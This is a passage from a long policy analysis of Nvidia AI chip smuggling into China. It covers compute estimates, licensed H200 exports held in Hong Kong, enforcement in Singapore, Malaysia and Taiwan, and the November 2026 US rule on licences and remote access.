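| Taiwan | Had curbed direct chip exports after early 2023 | Stop for Supermicro's servers; B300 case |

The German research institute Ifo estimates that more than a third of the EU military goods reaching Russia go through Turkey and 23% through China, according to Adevărul's *Rusia a cumpărat produse Nvidia de peste 100 de milioane de euro*. China's share is much lower than the 75% in the KSE data because Ifo tracks only goods from the EU, while the KSE figure includes everything China makes.

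Smugglers choose different countries partly because they need different cover stories. Someone ordering thousands of accelerators has to look like a data centre operator, which is easier in Malaysia than in Kyrgyzstan, but any electronics wholesaler can order ordinary chips. Russia's suppliers also favour countries that have not joined the sanctions. Singapore and Taiwan, both stops on routes to China, have imposed their own export controls on Russia.

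A surge in a smaller neighbour's imports can reveal trade bound for Russia, as it has in Kazakhstan. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western exports of network equipment to Russia's customs union partners rose, mainly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. Kazakhstan is the most common destination in suspected schemes of this kind, and goods can pass from there into Russia without crossing an ordinary customs border. Bruegel's *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* reports that imports from Western countries rose massively in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and concludes that the goods probably ended up in Russia.

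Analysts could see these increases because the countries had previously bought so little. As a hypothetical example, an extra $10 million a month would multiply the imports of a country that normally buys $2 million worth by six, but would add only 1% to those of a trading port that buys $1 billion worth. Risinger and colleagues say this is why they can't separate goods bound for Russia from the ordinary trade of Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

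The surge in network equipment doesn't prove that every router went to Russia. Kazakhstan's own detailed export figures stop in February 2024, so outsiders can't trace where equipment went from there after that date. The Netherlands, Russia's main supplier of network equipment before the war, shows no similar increase in its exports to the customs union. Risinger and Hilgenstock find little evidence that Western exporters rerouted their former Russian trade through these countries on a large scale. Diversion may therefore be easiest to spot in Russia's small neighbours even if most of it happens elsewhere.

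## How much do smuggled chips add to what China can buy, make and rent?

Smuggled chips probably provide about a third of the AI computing capacity inside China, or a little under a quarter if the total includes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both shares depend on Epoch AI's central estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, so they are as uncertain as that estimate.

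### The four sources at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk has estimated all four sources of China's computing power in the same unit and for roughly the same date.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
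| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Nvidia's reduced models for China make up most of the legal imports. About 1.5 million H20s provide nearly half of the capacity in that row, and 116,000 H800s provide another quarter. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic capacity. The estimates count chips sold, so they include any that have since burned out.

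A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared numbers only after finishing their estimates, but the second acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If those are 16-bit operations, the total is 1.6 million H100e, because an H100 does about 990 trillion of them per second. That is close to 1.8 million, the total of ChinaTalk's first three rows. If they are 8-bit operations, the total is 800,000 H100e.

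### Checking the claim of a third

Epoch AI says that its 660,000 H100e would be roughly a third of China's computing power. It also says that the cases on its list, nearly 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. The second statement implies that legal and domestic chips provide

300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 million H100e,

and the smuggled share is then

660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) = 35%.

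So the two statements are consistent. The share is 19% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the high end. It is 33% using ChinaTalk's somewhat larger total for legal and domestic chips.

Smuggled chips increased the computing capacity inside China by more than half, from 1.2 million H100 equivalents to 1.86 million, and make up about a third of that total. Their share falls to about 23% when ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing is included.

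### Licensed chips that mostly stopped in Hong Kong

Licensed imports could have overtaken smuggling in 2026. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 counts as one H100e, and under the January 2026 rule's performance limit an MI325X can count for at most a third more. The approved chips would have provided at least 879,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in over two years.

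The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having ties to the Chinese military. The total across all approvals is very close to the rule's cap on sales to China, which *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, estimated at about 890,000 chips.

Few of these chips reached mainland China. About ten companies had American approval by May, but none had received any chips. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries by August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the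 mainland.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by the United States | 879,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

The last two rows come from Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing was withholding approval for large imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Hong Kong can't power the stored chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 600,000 chips would need 900 megawatts. If each chip costs $25,000 and lasts five years, together they lose about $8 million in value a day.

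Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, that is 64,000 to 96,000 chips, which fits deliveries of 10,000 each to several companies. But the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

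On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and planned no more shipments. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept the chips even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

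Even 100,000 delivered chips would be about a fifth of the 480,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025. The approvals therefore probably reduced demand for smuggled H200s much less than their number suggests. With the 25% American tariff, a licensed chip would cost about $31,000, against roughly $50,000 on the black market. If Beijing let the licensed chips in, Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay the black-market price.

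Some of the licensed trade may have involved smugglers. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, calls them fake companies set up to smuggle chips, an allegation no court has tested. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), an unsigned repost, adds that New York Times reporters found empty offices at both companies' addresses.

### What China makes itself

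Chinese-made chips add more nominal capacity than smuggled ones, but they seem to be less useful for training. ChinaTalk rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.77 of an H100, based on its advertised speed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at DeepSeek concluded that it performs only 60% as well as an H100. Using the 60% figure instead would lower the domestic total by about 110,000 H100e.

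The performance of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places it between the H100 and the H200, but also gives an estimate of 2.8 times the H20. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, so that estimate would give the 950PR less than half the processing power of an H200.

Chinese chips compete much better at running finished models than at training them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. This partly explains why companies still want smuggled Nvidia chips for training. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced computing in China while weaker machines are underused, partly because of incompatible software. Adding up H100e therefore overstates China's usable supply.

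Domestic production may not grow quickly enough to replace smuggling. Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. At 2.3 H100e per B300, Huawei's output would be about 140,000 to 370,000 H100e, which is probably less than smugglers brought into China in 2025.

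One obstacle to chip production in China is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. HBM can also be smuggled, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

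### What China rents

Remote access is probably China's largest source of advanced chips, but its size is the least certain because cloud providers don't publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

The upper limit includes every chip that might be for rent. King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that don't offer cloud services, and chips reserved for the leading American AI companies. The lower limit comes from reported rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it. ChinaTalk's estimate of a million is higher because it includes an allowance for unreported rentals.

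The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives the quantities as 1 million H100 equivalents out of 4.6 million, rising to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million. These are 22% and 32%, close to the fractions Singh reports.

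But the first pair of figures leaves 3.6 million H100e from other sources, twice ChinaTalk's figure for a year earlier. Huawei's expected output accounts for at most a fifth of that increase. The institute may have counted licensed H200s that never left Hong Kong, or assumed much more smuggling. Its forecast for 2027 also predates the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented in distant data centres for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating with the data centres, but only the links between the chips need to be fast. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia.

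### Who uses the smuggled chips?

Smuggled chips matter out of proportion to their share because they include models that China can't import legally. About half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells such as the B200. Fewer than 100,000 B200s have as much computing capacity as all 1.5 million H20s that China bought. Training a model on fewer, faster chips also requires fewer connections between them. The gap is smaller for running finished models, because the H20 has unusually fast memory.

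There is growing evidence that leading Chinese AI companies use Blackwells. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on them. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwells. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training.)

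Such patterns could reveal which kind of chip a company used, but not where the chip was. A company could have rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, for example. For most of these companies, the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether they used smuggled chips or rented ones.

Purchases by Chinese universities are easier to trace. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found, mostly at institutions with government and defence ties, would fill only seven standard servers. Together, they would need about 14 years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. But a single server can run a capable model or adapt one to a military task, so who bought the chips matters more than how much computing power they add.

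Military users can also benefit from licensed chips. The United States approved H200s for four companies on the Pentagon's list, and IAPS argues that nobody can feasibly control who uses licensed chips once they are in China. Smuggling matters more to buyers that BIS would refuse outright and to anyone who wants Blackwell chips inside China.

### The case that smuggling matters little

Sceptics can point out that the smuggled chips are worth little compared with national AI spending. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese think tank's projection that AI spending in 2026 will be $840 billion in America and $220 billion in China, with $160 billion of the Chinese total going to capital investment. The 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 would have cost about $14 billion at black-market prices, which is less than 2% of the American figure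 and about 9% of China's capital investment, which also pays for things other than chips.

Smuggling still narrows the gap between China and the United States, though the United States remains far ahead. King attributes about 16 million H100e to the main American cloud providers. That is 13 times China's legal and domestic supply, but less than nine times its supply when Epoch AI's total for smuggled chips is included. The smuggled chips are about equal to what one American company, xAI, had at the time, and they seem to be scattered among many Chinese buyers.

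Another objection is that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled systems, and ChinaTalk says it's unclear how well other engineers could repair one. Breakdowns do the most harm in training, where one failed machine can hold up thousands of others. But about 40% of the smuggled chips would have to be out of service before their share of the capacity inside China fell from a third to a quarter. Chinese customers were also paying up to twice the manufacturer's price, which suggests they could get the chips to work.

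Sceptics also point to efficiency. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese companies are adapting to hardware limits, and credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. Testifying to a House committee in April 2026, Chan likewise linked China's focus on efficiency partly to its limited access to computing power and capital.

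Efficiency makes a country's chip count a poor guide to the quality of its models, but it also makes each chip more valuable. A method that halves the computing needed for a model lets the same smuggled chips train two models instead of one. American companies can adopt many of the same methods. If DePue is right about the Blackwells, DeepSeek has been using advanced chips as well as efficient methods. The requests to ship 3.4 million more chips to China suggest that its companies still need them.

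A stronger sceptical argument is that smuggled chips are replaceable. When Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells in Malaysia, a company that lost a smuggled chip might just have rented another, so smuggling may have added less than its share of the total implies. This argument never applied to work that had to stay in China, such as military projects, and it has been weaker since November 2026, when the United States restricted large-scale rentals.

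## What have the transit countries done?

Stopping chips on their way through Asia depends mostly on the countries they pass through, because American agents cannot search a warehouse in Johor or arrest a trader in Singapore on their own authority. Those countries have no general duty to enforce American law, and they have mostly acted where one of their own laws applied. Singapore has charged people with lying to server makers, Malaysia has seized servers at its main airport, and Taiwanese prosecutors have brought a case over forged documents. As of early December 2026, none of these cases seems to have produced a conviction.

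### What a transit country stands to lose

Data-centre and cloud projects accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, followed by China and Singapore with roughly equal amounts. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia would lose tenants if its government drove Chinese customers away, but it would lose its supply of chips if Washington decided that it was letting them through to China.

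In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The pause affected legitimate data centres as well as smugglers.

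Singapore has more at stake as a trading port. The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* reports that its re-exports of integrated circuits were 73.1% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. However, that category includes many chips besides accelerators. Singapore also wants to keep working with both the United States and China. On the day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American inspectors, he welcomed a Chinese proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation between China and Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*.

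### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's second trade minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament in February 2025 that the country has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows controls that many countries share, including those of the UN Security Council (CNA, *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*). The American chip rules are unilateral, so sending an Nvidia server abroad is not in itself a crime in Singapore.

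Server makers ask buyers who will use the machines. In Singapore, a buyer who names a false user may be committing fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors there can therefore bring a case without first showing that the servers reached China.

The police started investigating after an anonymous tip and raided 22 sites on 26 February 2025, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. They arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three the next day. Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, of the Aperia group of companies, allegedly deceived Dell and Supermicro over about $250 million worth of servers. Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly told Supermicro that a company he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep about $140 million worth of servers and lease them out. The two sums make up the $390 million usually quoted for the case.

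Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July they added charges, including the first against companies, as CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized* (2026) reports. The fraud charges now cover statements made to Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about $42 million, which Wei allegedly bought partly with the proceeds.

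In November 2026 Singaporean prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingjie, with 41 counts of acquiring the proceeds of crime. Two companies in which he held senior posts allegedly bought 917 servers, worth more than $100 million in total, from Aperia International, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the total was only slightly above $100 million, the servers averaged about $109,000 each. Eight H100s alone would have cost about $200,000 at the manufacturer's price, so many of these servers may have held fewer or weaker accelerators, or none. The authorities don't claim that all of them contained Nvidia chips. If Aperia's other purchases were similar, Epoch AI overestimated the number of chips when it converted the company's $250 million into 10,000 chips.

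Five people and six companies now face charges. Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges against them, according to their lawyers in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

Singapore's investigators could trace the first servers only as far as Malaysia. The law minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and needed documents from the United States because the suppliers had American links. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in a statement, reported in Berita Harian's *MHA*, that officials asked the Americans in July 2025 to get Supermicro to cooperate. It said they had repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 but had received only limited help. American prosecutors unsealed their own case over Supermicro's sales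 in March 2026, and may have been reluctant to share evidence while preparing it.

Fraud law also leaves gaps. It may not reach a buyer who planned to keep the servers but sold them a year later. It is harder to apply if someone at the supplier already knew the truth, as American prosecutors allege about Supermicro's sales to Company-1.

A more basic problem with the Megaspeed investigation is that none of the six people still under investigation has been in Singapore since it began. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS came to check the company's goods and documents. The US Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024.

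On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced the new licences, Wong said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there and that his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using their chips (The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later he said the two governments were working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

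The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed was a check of this kind, so the offer mainly extends what Singapore had already allowed. Most of the Nvidia products billed to Singapore never go there, so inspectors would probably learn more from companies' purchase records than from visits to their data centers.

### Malaysia's permit and airport seizures

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Ying Xian Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* said the rule also covered chips entering Malaysia, but The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that importers need no licence. The later account is more likely to be right, because the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that his officials didn't know who was importing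 the chips.

Exporters who know or suspect that chips may go to a restricted use must also give Malaysia's trade ministry 30 days' notice, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). A smuggler who declares servers as something else will not comply, so enforcement depends on customs officers opening boxes. Officers have done this at least twice in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

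| Date of inspection | Servers | Value | Declared as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2026 | 72 | RM52.9 million | Computer components |
| 15 October 2026 | 30 | RM49.5 million | Electronic components |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each as those in June, so they probably contained newer chips. Customs officials link at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total, to the same syndicate, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). That is about $24 million, or 5% of the value of what allegedly went from Company-1 to China in a few weeks of 2025.

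Both shipments were only passing through the airport. Servers that enter Malaysia for a data centre and leave months later would be harder to catch. The GB300 rack found in Shanghai may be an example. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said on 30 November that it had lawfully sent the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025 and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. Malaysia's permit rule was already in force, so anyone who then sent the rack abroad without a permit broke Malaysian law as well as American law. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplying the customer if there was a breach.

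Malaysian ministers have sounded less sure of their powers. On 12 November Johari said he could not see which law to use against Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, if it had bought GPUs for its own data centres, Reuters reported. The Digital Ministry was still reviewing whether existing laws could deal with re-exports, according to The Vanguard USA. These doubts are hard to reconcile with the permit rule, or with the customs investigations under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Part of the explanation may be that the permit rule doesn't cover chips that left before July 2025.

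The government also gave conflicting accounts of whether anyone was investigating. Johari said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had formally asked for an investigation. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country, and denied having cleared the company. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, then said that police had been looking into alleged chip diversion since April 2025. He would not say whether they had found evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

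Nobody in Malaysia seems to have received a penalty beyond losing the goods. Customs summoned a freight forwarder after the June seizure and another Malaysian firm after the October one, but announced no charges against either.

### What Malaysia wants data centres to disclose

Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. The disclosure duties he announced in November would give officials some of the information they lack, but will cover only GPUs that are subject to US controls, according to The Straits Times. Officials will not get that information soon, because the Digital Ministry expects to bring its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

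In the meantime he has asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, so that customs can check whether the machines later leave the country (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). He has also asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. The US government may not have a complete list, since most of these sales needed no American licence before 19 November. Malaysia could also check its own customs records, which helped reveal the scale of Megaspeed's imports.

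Malaysia's government responded faster to the American blacklisting. A day later, the trade ministry promised to advise data centres against serving the seven firms. It added that only two of the three firms listed under Malaysia were Malaysian, and that the third, PT Megaspeed International, was not operating there, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

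Landlords don't have to follow this kind of advice, but they also need lenders and investors. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, is ending its contracts for 18 megawatts of capacity with Speedmatrix, a unit of Megaspeed. DayOne has put a multibillion-dollar share offering in the United States on hold and would need to remove all links to Megaspeed to win investors back. American banks had already tightened the wording of their loans to Bridge Data Centres, Megaspeed's former landlord.

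### Taiwan's plan to make the exports a crime

Taiwan can stop servers earlier in the supply chain than the other transit countries can, because its factories build so many of them. But as of October 2026, sending AI chips to China without authorisation was not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026).

The Keelung prosecutors therefore relied on the Criminal Code's provisions on forged documents. Jacobs reports in *Taiwan is cracking down on AI chip smuggling* that they said the first suspects "fully knew" that the United States strictly regulates such sales and had falsely declared where the servers were going. As in Singapore, the alleged offence was the false statement, so an exporter who openly named a Chinese buyer would not have committed it, though he would still have broken American law.

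Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said on 12 October that the government would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. Shipping them to China without permission would then be an offence under the Foreign Trade Act, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Kung linked the plan to commitments in Taiwan's trade deal with the United States but gave no starting date.

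The fine alone would deter few smugglers, and the prison term matters much more. At the prices quoted earlier, a server with eight accelerators sells in China for $100,000 to $200,000 more than it cost, so the mark-up on one server would cover the maximum fine.

### How the countries compare

| | Singapore | Malaysia | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on the export itself | None for these chips | Permit since July 2025 | Planned, no date |
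| Law used so far | Fraud and money laundering | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Forgery of documents |
| Inspection | Police raids; American checks by agreement | Airport inspections; data-centre disclosure planned | Raid on Supermicro's Taipei offices |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for fraud | Seizure of goods; no charges reported | Up to five years under the planned rule |
| Results | Five people and six companies charged | At least five linked cases | Nine people indicted |

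Malaysia has the most direct legal power of the three, but there are no reports of it using that power in court. Singapore has got furthest with prosecutions, despite having no law against exporting the chips. One reason is probably that Singapore's police could start with evidence of false statements by companies in Singapore, while Malaysian customs officers mostly find boxes whose owners may be abroad.

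Acting on an American request, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs, according to Hindustan Times. The raid came too late to show whether the hardware Megaspeed had imported into Indonesia had gone to another Megaspeed site or to China.

### Objections from Beijing and from the transit countries

Beijing condemned Taiwan's government in 2025 for restricting exports to Huawei and SMIC, and Tom's Hardware expects controls on AI servers to provoke Beijing again. Singapore and Malaysia have tried to avoid taking sides. Wong warned in Beijing in June 2025 that the more a country restricts others, the more they will look for alternatives (Mint's *South-East Asia makes an AI power grab*). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that he would not accept conditions preventing Chinese companies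 from investing and making chips in Malaysia, according to Head Topics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*. Johari complained the same day that the US expected Malaysia to enforce American rules without telling it who the importers were.

The two governments have different worries about the new American licences. Wong expects Singapore to manage any loss of transshipment, but is more concerned about local companies and data centres. American-owned buyers are exempt from the licences if they meet reporting requirements, so a Singaporean cloud company may have to wait for a licence when its American competitor doesn't.

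Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, has promised to comply and played down the cost. He says that Western companies dominate the country's largest data centres and mostly use the capacity themselves. If he is right, the American exemption will protect much of the industry, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the estimate that half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that economic growth in 2027 would fall by 0.19 percentage points at worst, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That assumes six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The loss would be small for an economy growing by about 5% a year, but individual companies face a greater risk. YTL Power, which owns a data-centre business with possible links to Megaspeed,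 lost an eighth of its market value in one week in November, before Washington had announced the licences.

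## Can United States controls stop the diversion?

American controls can probably make diversion slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to end it. Since 19 November 2026 BIS has been able to refuse most sales to Malaysia or Thailand before the servers leave the factory, a power it lacked when the largest known schemes were running. But its officials still have to tell a real data centre from a front company, and smugglers can buy in other countries, including the United States.

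### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Such an announcement is unusual, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen it happen before. WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was split over whether to act. The rule is an "interim final rule", which binds companies immediately, and BIS is collecting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

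Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and companies there need one to pass the chips on to each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case. According to The National Law Review (2026), it considers how well the buyer's country controls exports and how closely that country works with BIS on enforcement. A government that lets American inspectors in, as Singapore has offered to do, may therefore make it easier for its companies to get licences.

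Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The supplier must list the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product and the quantity. These reports and the licence applications should give BIS much of the buyer list that Malaysia's trade minister has been asking for, but only for sales made since the rule took effect.

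The United Arab Emirates gets easier treatment. Exports there need a licence unless every party is on a preapproved list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That exception comes from a separate July 2026 rule. Where a licence is still needed, BIS presumes approval, according to A&O Shearman.

The other main part covers data centres everywhere. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, the American measure of processing power. For the H100 that is

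12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

which agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

| Hardware | TPP each | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

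At the manufacturer's price, 758 H100s cost about $19 million. They would need roughly a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the scale of leading models in 2023. So a Chinese company that stays under the limit can still adapt and run models, but it can't train a competitive one from scratch quickly enough to be useful. The limit is tighter for B300s because their TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, and at 8 bits, 222 of them have only as much computing power as about 510 H100s.

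BIS counts sites that share work as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. It counts unconnected sites separately, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 750 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. These would be plenty for answering users' questions but unsuitable for one large training run.

The data-centre control also applies to chips that are already installed. If an operator in Johor starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers have to warn their customers about this when they sell without a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). American-run data centres are not exempt, so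 an American cloud company that can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence may still need one to rent them to ByteDance.

Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition they would break by continuing without one. The firm also questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate rented computing at all. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it this authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

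The data-centre control has one exemption, for computers that only recommend products, services or content, such as those that choose which videos to show. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The same chips can also train a language model, so BIS would need some way to check what the computers are used for.

### What the rule changes for a smuggler

The country licences would have covered most of the known smuggling. Hardware bought through Company-1, Megaspeed, Aperia and Li Ming makes up about 268,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list of cases, or 95%. Company-1 was reportedly Thai, and the other buyers were in Singapore. Under the new rule, each buyer would have had to give BIS its name, its owners and the address of its data centre before receiving a server. If anyone had checked, BIS would probably not have approved $2.5 billion worth of servers for a company with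 a small data centre in Bangkok.

That 95% overstates what the rule will stop, because smugglers can change their methods. A front company can send BIS the same false leases that Company-1 allegedly showed to Supermicro. This would be riskier, since lying to BIS is itself a crime, but the people behind the company may be out of reach in China.

Smugglers could get around the controls more simply by using the exemption for American buyers. Hao Global, the shell company in the Houston case, was Texan. A similar company could rent a hall in Johor and order servers for it as an American buyer. The supplier would have to file a monthly report but would not have to wait for permission. The exemption would not apply if the shell's real parent were Chinese, but someone would first have to discover who owned it.

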